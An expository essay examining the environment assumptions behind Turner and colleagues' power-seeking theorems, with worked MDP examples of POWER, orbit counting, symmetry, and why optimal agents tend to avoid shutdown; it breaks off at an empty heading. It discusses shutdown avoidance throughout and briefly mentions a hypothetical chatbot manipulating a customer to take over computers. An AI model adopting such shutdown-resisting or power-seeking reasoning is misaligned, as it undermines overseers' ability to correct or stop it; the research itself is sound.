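# Environment assumptions behind power-seeking theorems and attempts to relax them

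## What the power-seeking theorems prove, and about what kind of environment

A power-seeking theorem gives conditions under which agents with many different goals would all do best by gaining or keeping control over their surroundings. The theorems grew out of an informal idea called instrumental convergence, which holds that some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on or holding resources, help with almost any final goal. An observer might therefore expect an agent to pursue them even without knowing its final goal. Stephen Omohundro put the idea forward in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, and many researchers who worry that advanced AI will resist human control rely on it. Sceptics answered that its proponents were attributing human drives to machines. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador wrote in 2019 that artificial intelligence never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct.

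*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addresses the dispute mathematically. In its theorems, the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment, not from instincts. When some actions leave more options open than others, more goals favour those actions. The paper was revised several times, and the version published in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, became the basis for most later work. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) names only one power-seeking theorem with a different starting point, an earlier result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares.

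The theorems are proved for a mathematical object, and how far they apply to anything else depends on how closely it matches that object. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is broadly sympathetic to instrumental convergence, but objects that the existing theorems make "substantial assumptions about the decision situations the agent faces" and so give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. How serious this objection is depends on the particular assumptions, most of which already appear in the small example at the start of Turner and colleagues' paper.

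### Two rooms and a shutdown state

The example is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule, called the dynamics, that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

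The example has eight states. From the start state, the agent can enter a left room, enter a right room, or shut down. Shutdown is a terminal state, and neither room has a way back to the start. The right room has an entry state that leads to either of two inner states, an upper and a lower one. In each inner state, the agent can stay for as long as it likes or cross to the other. The left room has the same layout, except that the agent cannot stay in the upper state and must move to the lower one. Every action in this example is deterministic, though the general model allows random outcomes.

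A policy determines which action the agent takes in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number at every step it spends there. The discount rate γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it is one step away and about 0.35 if it is ten steps away.

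Setting rewards aside, a policy's visit distribution lists its number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. With γ = 0.9, an agent that shuts down at once has 1 visit to the start and 9 discounted visits to shutdown. An agent that goes right and settles in the lower state has 1 visit to the start, 0.9 to the entry and 8.1 to the lower state. If it goes left, heads for the upper state and then alternates between the upper and lower states, the last 8.1 visits split into about 4.26 for the upper state and 3.84 for the lower. Each list adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ).

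A policy's value under a reward function is the sum, over all states, of its visits to each state multiplied by that state's reward. The goal determines the rewards, and the visit distributions capture everything the environment contributes. Turner and colleagues can therefore compare two parts of an environment by comparing the sets of visit distributions they make available, without specifying a reward function.

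Deterministic policies can produce one visit distribution by shutting down, four by going left and six by going right. A distribution is non-dominated if it is the unique best choice for at least one reward function, and many of these are not. For example, it is never uniquely best to visit the right room's upper state once and then settle in the lower one, because an agent that prefers the lower state would go there directly. Shutdown has one non-dominated distribution and each room has two. In the right room, the agent can stay in whichever inner state it prefers, but in the left room, an agent that prefers the upper state can be there only every other step.

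### POWER, and how often an action is optimal

Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve goals in general, and they measure it by averaging over goals. Take a state, draw a reward function at random, and work out the value of the best policy from that state. The average of this optimal value over many draws is nearly what they want, with two defects. It includes the reward of the state the agent already occupies, over which it no longer has any say, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. They subtract the one and rescale to cure the other:

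POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the optimal value from state s and R(s) is the reward at s. The rescaling puts POWER on the same scale as a single step's reward.

Suppose that each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state can only receive that state's reward forever, so the state's POWER is 1/2, the mean of one uniform draw. This is the lowest POWER any state can have under this distribution. In the right room's lower state, the agent can choose the larger of two rewards and receive it at every step from the next one onwards. The expected maximum of two uniform draws is 2/3, so this state's POWER is 2/3 at every discount rate.

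For the left room's lower state, let x be its reward and y the reward of the upper state. If x is larger, the agent stays, and its rescaled value is x. If y is larger, it shuttles between the two states, and the value is (y + γx)/(1 + γ), a weighted average that gives more weight to the upper state because the agent visits it first. Averaging over all draws gives 1/2 + 1/(6(1 + γ)). For a very short-sighted agent this is close to 2/3, because only the next step counts and the agent can choose it freely. As γ approaches 1 it falls to 7/12, about 0.58, because an agent that prefers the upper state still has to spend half its time in the lower one.

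POWER describes a position and does not by itself predict behaviour. To predict behaviour, Turner and colleagues use a separate quantity, the probability that an action is optimal. This is the chance that a randomly drawn reward function has some optimal policy that takes the action. In the two-room example, with independent uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, a direct calculation gives a probability of about 47% for going right, 29% for going left and 24% for shutting down immediately.

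That share is large because the environment is tiny. An early version of the paper has a theorem for deterministic environments in which every worthwhile path ends in a state where the agent can remain. If there is no discounting and rewards are independent and identically distributed, each final state is equally likely to be the best. One shutdown state among a hundred final states would then be optimal for 1% of goals. The popular summary that almost all goals favour survival depends on the environment having many final states, which the two-room example does not have.

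Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action leading to less POWER is more likely to be optimal. From a starting state, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The state with more POWER is a detour for most goals, because the other route reaches the same destinations more directly. Optimal policies therefore do not seek POWER by definition. Any link between the two depends on the structure of the particular environment, which the theorems' conditions specify.

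### What "for most reward functions" means

All the figures so far depend on the distribution the reward functions are drawn from. Uniform, independent rewards are convenient, but nobody designs or trains a system that way, and a sufficiently lopsided distribution could make any part of any environment look attractive. The published version avoids choosing a distribution by taking any reward function and considering its orbit, which is the set of all versions made by reassigning its rewards among the states.

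The simplest reward function for the two-room environment gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the other seven. Its orbit has eight members.

| State with the reward of 1 | Optimal first move |
|---|---|
| Shutdown | Shut down |
| Start | All three moves tie |
| Left entry | Left |
| Left upper | Left |
| Left lower | Left |
| Right entry | Right |
| Right upper | Right |
| Right lower | Right |

Three versions favour going right over shutting down, and one favours shutting down. Right and left tie at three each. A claim holds "for most reward functions" when, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour the first option as favour the second. A tie is enough, so "most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech.

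The rooms differ when the rewards are reversed, so that one state has a reward of 0 and the other seven have a reward of 1. There are eight versions of this example, one for each position of the 0. Going right is optimal and going left is not in two of them, where the 0 is in the left entry state or the left lower state. Going left is optimal and going right is not in only one, where the 0 is in the right entry state. The two moves tie in the other five.

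No orbit reverses that order, at any discount rate. Suppose a reward function favours going left, and the reward of each left-room state is swapped with that of its counterpart on the right. The agent can now do on the right whatever it could do on the left, for the same rewards, so the swapped function favours going right, or at worst makes the two equal. Different reward functions have different partners under the swap, so those that favour left can never outnumber those that favour right. Turner and colleagues say that the right room contains a copy of the left one, meaning that its options include the left room's after some states are swapped in pairs. The argument only requires an environment that permits the swap, and doesn't need probabilities over goals.

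How shutdown compares with the rooms, by contrast, depends on the discount rate. Thorstad's otherwise careful restatement of the model ranks shutdown below both rooms at every discount rate, which is wrong because of the entry states. An agent that shuts down collects the shutdown state's reward from the next step on, while an agent that goes right must first pass through the entry. For example, a reward function with six 1s, one 1/2 and one 0 has 56 versions. At any discount rate below 1, shutting down is optimal and going right is not in 14 versions, while the reverse is true in 12, so more versions favor shutdown.

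Turner and colleagues' shutdown result concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Such an agent ignores any state it only passes through, so all that matters is the recurrent state distribution, the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state. Counted this way, the same 56 versions split 14 to 2 in favour of going right over shutting down. The general theorem is that average-optimal policies tend to end up in whichever part of the environment has the larger set of recurrent state distributions, where "larger" again means containing a copy of the other set. So they tend not to end up in any given state where an agent can remain, as long as there are other such states. Models usually represent shutdown as such a state, so the result covers it.

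The published paper makes two claims that hold under different conditions. It shows that keeping options open tends to be optimal at every discount rate, but only when the larger set of options includes a step-for-step copy of the smaller one, with the same delays. It also shows that avoiding shutdown tends to be optimal under a looser condition on long-run outcomes, but this result is for an agent that does not discount future rewards.

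Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. An agent maximises the reward function it has, not the rearranged ones, so the number of rearrangements that favour survival is, in Thorstad's phrase, "motivationally inert". The objection is right as far as it goes, because a count over an orbit is not a probability, and turning it into one takes a further premise about how training selects among goals. Turner anticipated part of this point in the early version, arguing that if rewards chosen blindly tend to produce resistance to shutdown, designers need a specific reason to think that theirs will not. This argument does not assume that anyone will build agents with random goals, and Thorstad's objection does not defeat it. But it only justifies asking designers for evidence, not predicting that their agents will resist shutdown.

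### How the assumptions changed between versions

The first version of the paper appeared in 2019 as *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*. It covered only deterministic environments, in which every action has a single certain result. It also required each state's reward to be drawn independently from the same distribution, and its cleanest results held only without discounting. A cruder theorem covered other discount rates with a loose bound. For example, under uniform rewards, if one successor state contributes 100 times as much POWER as another, an optimal policy is at least 50 times as likely to pass through it. Turner wrote at the time that little of interest could be proved without identically distributed rewards.

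In a 2020 follow-up post, *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, Turner listed the starting assumptions and marked those that were no longer needed. The theorems now allowed discounting and chance events. They also covered environments where the next state depends on the last several states, because redefining a "state" as a stretch of recent history turns such an environment into an ordinary MDP. Three assumptions remained unmarked: identically distributed rewards, an optimal agent, and a "finite and fully observable" environment. The post originally included proof sketches for more general reward distributions, but Turner removed them after coming to think that the real theorems would look different.

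An intermediate version of the paper shows that, even if rewards are assumed to be independent and identically distributed, the layout of the environment does not always determine which path is more likely to be optimal. In one small environment, two paths are equally likely to be optimal when rewards are uniformly distributed. If high rewards become somewhat more common, while remaining independent and identically distributed, one path becomes more likely to be optimal, with probability (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20. Any general theorem would have to identify the special layouts that do determine the ranking.

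Orbits provided a way to do this, and the 2021 version dropped all three of the 2019 restrictions. It allows random dynamics, any discount rate (with average reward as the limiting case), and any reward distribution, though theorems about POWER require rewards to be bounded. The older setting remains a special case. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, rearranging the states leaves their distribution unchanged, so the orbit has one member and "for most" becomes an ordinary inequality. The 2021 version places almost no restrictions on the agent's preferences, so its argument depends mostly on the environment, which must contain the right copies.

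Turner separately addressed the assumption that the agent is optimal, which concerns the agent more than its environment. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for "highly intelligent agents" and, in the next chapter, extends the theory to learned policies. There was no comparable extension for the environment assumptions. The published theorems kept the requirements from 2020, along with others so basic to the MDP that Turner's list did not mention them.

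| Assumption about the environment | What it requires | What the proofs do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | There are finitely many states and actions. | Visit distributions are lists of fixed length, and every orbit is a finite set, so "at least as many" compares two whole numbers. |
| Fully observed | The agent always sees which state it is in. | A policy can choose its action by the true state, which puts every visit distribution within the agent's reach. |
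| Fixed dynamics | The transition probabilities are the same at every step. | One set of visit distributions describes everything that can follow from a state, whenever the agent arrives there. |
| Known dynamics | The agent acts as well as if it had the transition probabilities in hand. | POWER and optimality both take the best of all policies, including ones that a learner might never find. |
| Symmetric | One part of the environment contains a copy of another. | Swapping states turns each reward function that favours the smaller part into one that favours the larger. |

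The model also has only one agent. Other machines, institutions and people, including an operator who reaches for the off switch, can appear only as part of the dynamics, as fixed probabilities of what happens next.

Turner and colleagues do not present their theorems as a description of the world, and they warn in their conclusion that "many real-world tasks are partially observable" and that training seldom produces an optimal policy. They add that the theorems do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

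## The symmetry condition, and how often real environments meet it

To compare two sets of options, Turner and colleagues' theorems require a relabelling of states that maps every worthwhile option in the smaller set to an option in the larger one. Where no such relabelling exists, the theorems do not apply, even if one set has a thousand options and the other has two. How much of the world they cover therefore depends heavily on how common this symmetry is.

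### What counts as a copy

An option here is a visit distribution, a list with one number per state, so rearranging the states rearranges the numbers. Turner and colleagues call two sets of options similar if a single rearrangement turns one set into the other. A set B contains a copy of a set A if A is similar to part of B through a rearrangement that only swaps states in pairs. The proof relies on the fact that repeating such a rearrangement undoes it.

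In the two-room environment, the swap exchanges each left-room state with its counterpart on the right and leaves the start and shutdown states unchanged. With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes left and settles in the lower state has discounted visit counts of 1 for the start, 0.9 for the left entry and 8.1 for the left lower state. The swap moves the last two counts to the matching right-room states, and the agent can produce the resulting counts by going right. The reverse fails when the agent settles in the right room's upper state, because no policy gives the left room's upper state a count of 8.1.

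The lists must match in every entry, so timing matters as well as destination. Suppose one action leads through one corridor state to a single final state, while another leads through two corridor states to a choice of a hundred final states. At γ = 0.9, the final state on the short route gets 8.1 discounted visits, but no final state on the long route gets more than 7.29, so none of the hundred options is a copy of the short route's option.

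The condition requires counterparts only for the non-dominated options in the smaller set, since an agent can always achieve its best value with one of those.

### Why the smaller set never wins the count

Let A be the smaller set of options and B the larger set, which contains a copy of A. For a reward function r, write V_A(r) for the best value that any option in A achieves, and V_B(r) for the best value in B. Let r′ be the reward function after the swap. Suppose that r favours the smaller set, so that V_A(r) is greater than V_B(r). Then

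V_B(r′) ≥ V_A(r) > V_B(r) ≥ V_A(r′)

The first inequality holds because swapping the states in both an option and the reward function leaves the option's value unchanged, so whatever the agent could earn from A under r, it can earn from the copy of A inside B under r′. The middle inequality is our assumption. The last follows from applying the first argument to r′, since a second swap turns r′ back into r. Comparing the first and last terms of the chain shows that r′ favours B.

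A numerical check uses the two rooms with γ = 0.9 and measures value per step, from the step after the start. The left entry and left lower states have a reward of 1, and the left upper state has 0. On the right, the entry state has 0, the upper state 0.8 and the lower state 0.5. Going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0.72. After the swap, going right is worth 1 and going left about 0.59. The left room is worth less than the 0.72 the right room had with the same rewards because the agent cannot stay in the left upper state, which now has the room's highest reward.

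The counting then works as it did for the two rooms. Undoing the swap recovers the original reward function, so no two reward functions share a partner. Therefore, at least as many versions favour B as favour A.

A rearrangement that cycles three states would break the last step of the chain, because applying it twice would not restore r. An earlier version of the paper allowed any rearrangement in its definition of similarity. Its proof could build a pairwise swap from the rearrangement because that version also required the two actions to lead to entirely separate regions.

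The same argument works for POWER. Because POWER is an average over many reward functions, we rearrange whole distributions of reward functions, and "for most" refers to the rearranged versions of a distribution.

### What each result demands

Four results in the published paper rest on this argument.

| Result | Condition | Conclusion | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | The options from one state contain a copy of the non-dominated options from another. | The first state has at least as much POWER, for most distributions of reward functions. | Any rate |
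| Proposition 6.9 | The options that begin with one action contain a copy of those that begin with another. | The first action tends to lead to more POWER and tends to be optimal. | Any rate |
| Theorem 6.13 | One set of recurrent state distributions contains a copy of another. | Average-optimal policies tend to end up in the first set. | None (average reward) |
| Corollary 6.14 | The agent can settle in at least two different states. | Average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any given one of them. | None (average reward) |

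Proposition 6.9 also requires that the agent have no other way into the regions that the two actions lead to, and that the swap leave all states outside those regions unchanged. An action is optimal only if it beats every alternative, so without these conditions the swap could raise the value of some third action, and the partner reward function might favour neither of the two being compared. The earlier version was stricter and excluded a small, visibly symmetrical environment merely because both routes could end in the same final state. The authors conjectured that this restriction was unnecessary, and the published version allows the two regions to overlap.

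Even so, proposition 6.9 asks a lot, and the authors themselves write that it needs "hard-to-satisfy environmental symmetries".

Theorem 6.13 compares only long-run behaviour, so the example with one final state against a hundred easily meets its conditions, though it fails those of proposition 6.9. The theorem still has a condition like the one on third actions, which is that the outcomes in the two sets must not share states with any other worthwhile long-run outcome.

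Corollary 6.14 has the weakest symmetry condition. An agent that settles in one state spends all its time there, so its recurrent state distribution has a 1 in that state's entry and 0 everywhere else. Swapping two states turns any such distribution into any other, so the environment needs no further regularity. However, the agent must be able to reach those states with certainty, which chance events can prevent.

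The corollary applies only to where the agent ends up. A robot that tends not to stay at one spot in a room forever may still cross that spot. Shutdown differs only because the agent cannot leave it, so an agent that does not end up shut down never entered that state.

Turner and colleagues note that an environment may have only one recurrent state distribution, for example if every policy leads to the same long-run pattern of visits. They describe their results as ill-suited to that case, which leaves the average-reward results nothing to compare.

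### How lopsided the count can be

A single swap guarantees only that the larger set will at least tie. The 2021 paper left open whether several different swaps would guarantee a majority.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that versions favouring the larger set outnumber those favouring the smaller by at least n to 1 if two conditions hold. First, there must be n rearrangements, each of which turns every version favouring the smaller set into one favouring the larger. Second, no two of these rearrangements can ever produce the same result, even from different starting versions. Each version favouring the smaller set then has n partners of its own that favour the larger.

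Their introductory example simplifies the video game Pac-Man to three final outcomes: death by a ghost, a cherry and an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The ghost has the highest utility in two of them, and a fruit has the highest in the other four. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's turns each assignment that favors the ghost into one that favors the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's turns each into one that favors the apple.

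The theorem, stated for rearrangements, also applies directly to copies. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, and the copies occupy separate states, then swapping the smaller set with each copy in turn satisfies the theorem's conditions. Each swap gives a different copy the highest value, so no two swaps produce the same result. With three copies, the larger set has the higher value in at least three versions for each one in which the smaller set does. The larger set is therefore at least as good as the smaller one in at least three quarters of every orbit.

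This sharpens the shutdown result for the two-room environment. Besides shutdown, the agent can settle in the left lower, right upper or right lower state. These are three separate copies of the shutdown option, so under average reward, shutdown can beat every alternative in at most a quarter of any orbit. The 24% figure for independent uniform rewards is just under that limit. An intermediate version of the paper has a larger example, a textbook grid world with eleven states, where the agent can stay in any state. One state represents shutdown and the other ten are alternatives, so for independent, identically distributed rewards, avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability 10/11, however complicated the steps needed to avoid it.

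A favourable ratio against one alternative doesn't mean the agent will take the action. In one environment from the intermediate version, going right is more likely to be optimal than any other action, but the probability that it is optimal is only 2/5.

The ratio also depends on how someone groups the alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first move in Montezuma's Revenge, another video game, for an agent that greedily takes whichever of five actions has the highest immediate reward. The agent picks one of the four actions other than "down" in at least four versions for every one in which it picks "down". But "down" has no special disadvantage, since the same calculation applies to "jump" or any other single action. A large ratio is evidence about power only if the larger group of outcomes corresponds to having more control, and the way a modeller divides the world into states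 can affect that too.

### More POWER, but less often optimal

In the last section's example of POWER and optimality pointing in opposite directions, the starting state leads to two others. The state with POWER 3/4 gives access to one place to settle and also has a passage to the other state. That other state, with POWER 2/3, gives access to two more places to settle. (These figures assume uniform rewards and γ close to 1.)

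Each of the three places is best for a third of reward functions. The passage is a longer route to two of them, so only a third of reward functions favour the state with more POWER. The passage gives the agent more options in that state, but an optimal agent almost never uses them.

A critic of the paper constructed a simpler case, which resembles a car on a one-way street. Five states stand in a row. In each of the first four, the agent can stay or move on to the next, and in the fifth it can only stay. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the POWER of each state and the probability that moving on is optimal once the agent has got that far are:

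| State | POWER | Probability that moving on is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/2 | No choice |

Every move forward reduces POWER, because the agent can never return to the state it leaves. Yet in the first three states, moving forward is better for most goals.

The critic asked which condition of the theorems this environment violates. Turner replied that the two actions do not lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes. An agent that stays in state 1 can still reach states 2 to 5 later, so everything available after moving is also available after staying. The POWER result applies and ranks staying higher. Theorem 6.13 also applies, but it compares settling in state 1 with settling in any of the four later states, and it favours settling in a later state. When the long-run outcomes of two actions are separate and one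 set contains a copy of the other, both results favour the same action.

Theorem 6.13 still holds for the last state. The agent ends up there with probability 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/5. If the last state is shutdown, the agent avoids it in the end under most goals, although under most goals it also takes the first step towards it.

The street is an instance of a general result. The intermediate version proves that, in the limit as γ approaches 1, staying put leads to at least as much POWER as any other action in any state where the agent can stay put. On this measure, a far-sighted agent seeks power by not losing options, and pursuing a goal often means giving some up. POWER therefore fits resistance to shutdown well but is an awkward measure of accumulating resources, where an agent ends up with more than it had.

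### Could the layout alone decide?

The copy condition is sufficient but not necessary, since most goals may still favour a set of options that contains no copy of another set. A complete criterion would use only the states and transitions to identify every environment in which most goals favour an action. The introduction to the intermediate version states that no such necessary and sufficient condition exists, but the proofs establish a narrower result.

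Two counterexamples use independent, identically distributed rewards. In the first, the small environment from the last section, two paths are equally likely to be optimal when rewards are uniformly distributed, but not when high rewards are more common. No rule based only on the layout could rank the paths correctly for both distributions. The second shows that the action leading to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. Going right leads to more POWER because it leaves the agent a further choice, while going up leaves it none. But for an agent with a discount rate of 0.12 and rewards tilted towards high values, going up is optimal with probability about 0.91.

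These examples rule out a layout-only criterion that works for every reward distribution. They still allow one for a single fixed distribution, such as the uniform one, because the environment and the discount rate then determine all the probabilities. They also allow one for the orbit claims in the published version. A claim that holds "for most reward functions" already quantifies over all reward functions, so its truth depends only on the environment and the discount rate.

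The remaining obstacle to a full criterion is the difficulty of the comparisons. Under average reward, the value of a loop of k states is the average of k rewards, so comparing two sets of loops means comparing the best of several averages. In the intermediate version, for example, we would need to know whether the largest of three averages, taken over 4, 4 and 5 draws, is more likely than not to exceed the largest of three others, taken over 4, 5 and 5 draws. Questions like this seldom have a neat general answer, and a full criterion would have to answer all of them. The copy condition identifies cases where a swap settles the comparison without calculation.

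### The dispute over which environments qualify

The same critic complained that the paper gives no reasonably simple description of the environments it covers and doesn't explain why that class of environments matters. By the critic's count, a reader has to work through about 19 non-trivial definitions to learn which environments are covered. Turner agreed that the conditions needed a clearer explanation but defended the choice of class, saying the theorems apply to most environments that people in the field want to reason about.

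Examples of environments that meet the condition include Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe against a fixed opponent, and any environment where an agent can either be shut down or settle in some other state. In tic-tac-toe, a move that loses at once leads to one final position, while a move that continues the game leads to several. Swapping final positions turns goals that favour losing at once into goals that favour playing on. Turner conceded that randomly generated environments are unlikely to meet the conditions.

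Turner expects symmetries outside such games because real environments are far from random. Space is regular, and many features of the world vary independently of one another. In a warehouse with identical aisles, for instance, swapping two aisles turns each journey down one into a journey down the other. Similarly, if a lamp's colour has no effect on how a robot moves, swapping "red" and "green" in the description of every state turns every possible journey into a possible journey.

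Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies for a robot crossing a room tend to avoid breaking a vase, because breaking it would reduce the available options. A critic objected that most reward functions are either indifferent to the vase or favour breaking it. Swapping "intact" and "broken" in every state turns each reward function that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase, so those favouring an intact vase cannot be in the majority.

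Turner answered that the claim was about breaking the vase immediately. An agent that leaves the vase intact can still break it later, but cannot repair it once broken. Every journey with a broken vase has a counterpart with an intact one, and leaving the vase intact at first also allows journeys that break it later. On this reading, the copy condition holds, and the critic's exchange is the swap that the proof uses. But the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because most goals might still favour breaking the vase eventually.

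The example also shows how easily an exact match fails. If the vase stands in a square that the robot could otherwise cross, breaking it opens a route that has no counterpart while the vase is intact. Turner acknowledged that the argument might narrowly fail to apply to this grid world, but thought it would apply if the robot could move the vase without destroying it.

The intermediate version of the paper takes another approach to unknown environments. It argues that nobody needs to write down the correct model of a real task if every reasonable model of the task would satisfy the theorems. This is persuasive for corollary 6.14, because almost any model that includes shutdown will include other states where an agent can remain. It is much less persuasive for proposition 6.9, because a one-step difference between two routes can decide whether a model qualifies.

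Both sides' examples concern particular decisions. Turner has cautioned that a theorem showing that most goals favour keeping options open in one situation does not imply that most goals do so in most situations in the same environment. A list of qualifying examples therefore cannot show how common such situations are, and neither the paper nor the discussion of it measures that.

### Environments that are nearly symmetrical

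Real aisles differ slightly in length, and real machines differ in speed. If the theorems needed exact symmetry in practice, these differences would mean that proposition 6.9 applied to almost nothing outside games and simulations. Turner and colleagues leave open the case of sets of options that are "almost similar".

A five-state example shows that the conclusion does not automatically carry over. From the start state, the agent can go left to a final state L, or right to a corridor state C, where it chooses between two final states, R1 and R2. The right side has more long-run options, and for an agent with γ = 0.99 the corridor accounts for only 1% of the discounted weight after the first move. Apart from that 1%, the right side contains a copy of the left.

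A reward function with the values 1, 1, 1, 0.995 and 0 has 20 versions. Going left is strictly better in nine of them, going right is strictly better in seven, and the other four are ties. Under average reward, where the corridor does not count, right is strictly better in eight versions and left in two. For any discount rate below 1, replacing 0.995 with a number between that rate and 1 gives the same nine-to-seven result, so however small the departure from symmetry, some orbit has more versions that favor left than right.

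The intermediate version has a result about discount rates γ near 1 that is consistent with this example. For independent, identically distributed rewards, both POWER and the probability that an option is optimal change continuously with γ. If either quantity is strictly larger on one side in the limit as γ approaches 1, it stays larger on that side once γ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the distribution, and the example shows that no single threshold below 1 works for every orbit.

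In the example, the left side wins nine times, but never by more than 0.01 in value per step. The right side wins seven times, four of them by 0.99 or more. A preference of 0.005 counts the same as a preference of 0.99, so very small differences in value can change which side has more wins.

A small change to the swap argument makes this precise. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. After the swap, each option in the smaller set may differ from its nearest match in the larger set for some share of its discounted time. Let δ be the largest such share. Using the nearest match instead of an exact copy adds an error of at most δ to each comparison, and the argument uses two such comparisons. So if a reward function favours the smaller set by more than 2δ, its swapped partner still favours the larger set. Reward functions that favour the smaller set by more than 2δ therefore cannot outnumber those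 that favour the larger set, but the argument does not cover smaller margins.

In the corridor example, δ is 0.01, and all nine of the left side's wins fall within the margin of 0.02. The exact theorem fails for two warehouse aisles that differ by one step in a hundred, but most of its conclusion still holds in practice, since a trained agent is unlikely to act reliably on a difference of 0.005. If a vase blocks the only short route across a room, δ could be large enough to cover most of the goals that anyone cares about, and the weaker version would then guarantee very little.

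## How the choice of states changes the result

The examples of the two rooms, the warehouse and the vase each used an undisputed list of states. The choice of list matters because the theorems give each state its own reward and then count the ways those rewards can be arranged. If a modeller describes one outcome as ten states, that outcome gets ten rewards and therefore ten chances to include the highest one.

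### One state or ten

Suppose an agent can either shut down or settle in one of two other states. Rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, and the agent maximises average reward. Each of the three final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is optimal with probability 1/3. Now suppose the agent chooses one of ten colours for its status light as it shuts down, and the modeller treats each colour as a separate state. Ten of the twelve final states are now shutdown states, so shutting down is optimal with probability 10/12.

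Counting over orbits gives the same answer. The ten shutdown states contain five separate copies of the pair X and Y, so by the result on multiple copies, shutting down is at least as good as continuing for at least five sixths of the reward functions in every orbit. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that, for Pac-Man, immediate death might maximise average reward under as few as one reward function in a million. Such a figure depends on how many states are counted on each side, so any arbitrary choice in listing the states affects it too.

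Splitting an option into more states does not always favour it. If X and Y also come in ten colours each, the count is 10 against 20 and the probability returns to 1/3. If chance picks the colour of the light, an agent that shuts down can expect only the average of the ten rewards, not the best of them. With uniform rewards, that average beats both X and Y with probability of about 0.26, below 1/3. An option gains from extra states only when the agent can choose among them and the other options don't gain as many.

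The Pac-Man example shows how much the result can depend on what the screen displays after death. Turner and colleagues assume that death leads to a "game over" state showing the final configuration, so each way of getting caught has its own game-over state. Dying immediately leads to only one of them. Because the ghosts keep moving, a live screen rarely stays the same, so most of the other states where the player can remain are probably game-over screens from later deaths. If every death led to the same blank screen, those alternatives would disappear, and the argument for avoiding immediate death would have to be based on loops of live play.

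### A log of past actions

The critic who proposed the one-way street also described a general way to avoid the theorems' conclusions. In the critic's example, which Turner quotes in *MDPs are not subjective*, a student records every action in a blog that no one reads. If the state includes the blog's text, different sequences of actions always lead to different states. The environment "unrolls" into a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and the critic concluded that all its states have equal POWER.

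In a small version, the agent always has two actions, A and B. At the start, A shuts the agent down and B takes it to a corridor, where A leads to X and B leads to Y. Shutdown, X and Y are terminal states, which formally means that the agent still chooses actions there but they all lead back to the same state. If each state also includes a log of the agent's first two actions, the log records a second action even after shutdown. There are then two terminal shutdown states, one for each possible second action.

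| Uniform, independent rewards | Without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| Final states after shutting down | 1 | 2 |
| Final states after going on | 2 | 2 |
| POWER just after shutting down | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| POWER just after going on | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability that shutting down is optimal (γ near 1) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The record is the only physical thing that has changed. With a log of any fixed length, the half of the tree that starts with A has the same structure as the half that starts with B, so each contains a copy of the other. In every orbit, and at every discount rate, exactly as many versions favour A as favour B.

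The claim that all states have equal POWER is strictly true only if the log never ends, which requires infinitely many states, a case the theorems don't cover. With a finite log, states at the same depth have equal POWER. This is enough for the critic's argument because the agent always chooses between states at the same depth.

The critic argued that complex environments often contain such a log without anyone adding one. A security camera in the room could serve as one, and so could deterministic physics that could run backwards, provided that different actions have different effects. Turner answered that a camera stops recording the agent's choices once someone destroys the agent, while the imagined log keeps recording them. If the log in the small example has room for ten actions and stops at shutdown, there is one shutdown state against 512 others, and shutting down is optimal with probability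 1/513. If the log continues after shutdown, the probability is 1/2. The critic replied that a robot confined to a box might still act, and so leave traces, without affecting anything outside.

Turner's second answer concerns the goals. In the unrolled environment, independent rewards over the original states become rewards that ignore the log. Under those rewards, shutting down is still optimal with probability 1/3. The result changes only if each log entry gets its own independent reward, which brings in goals such as having pressed B after shutdown. Turner accepts that most such goals, which are in effect utilities over histories, favour no particular action.

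The critic also gave a more practical example, a sales chatbot whose state is all the text written so far. If that text includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser, its environment is a regular tree. Turner agreed that most goals favour nothing in particular there, because no event in the world changes what the chatbot can write. The critic objected that a chatbot rewarded for the customer's payments might still get the most reward by manipulating the customer into starting a process that takes over most internet-connected computers. Both can be right, because Turner's claim is about most goals over text and the critic's is about one goal that a company might actually choose. Equal POWER in every state is therefore not evidence that a particular system is safe.

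### Who decides what the states are

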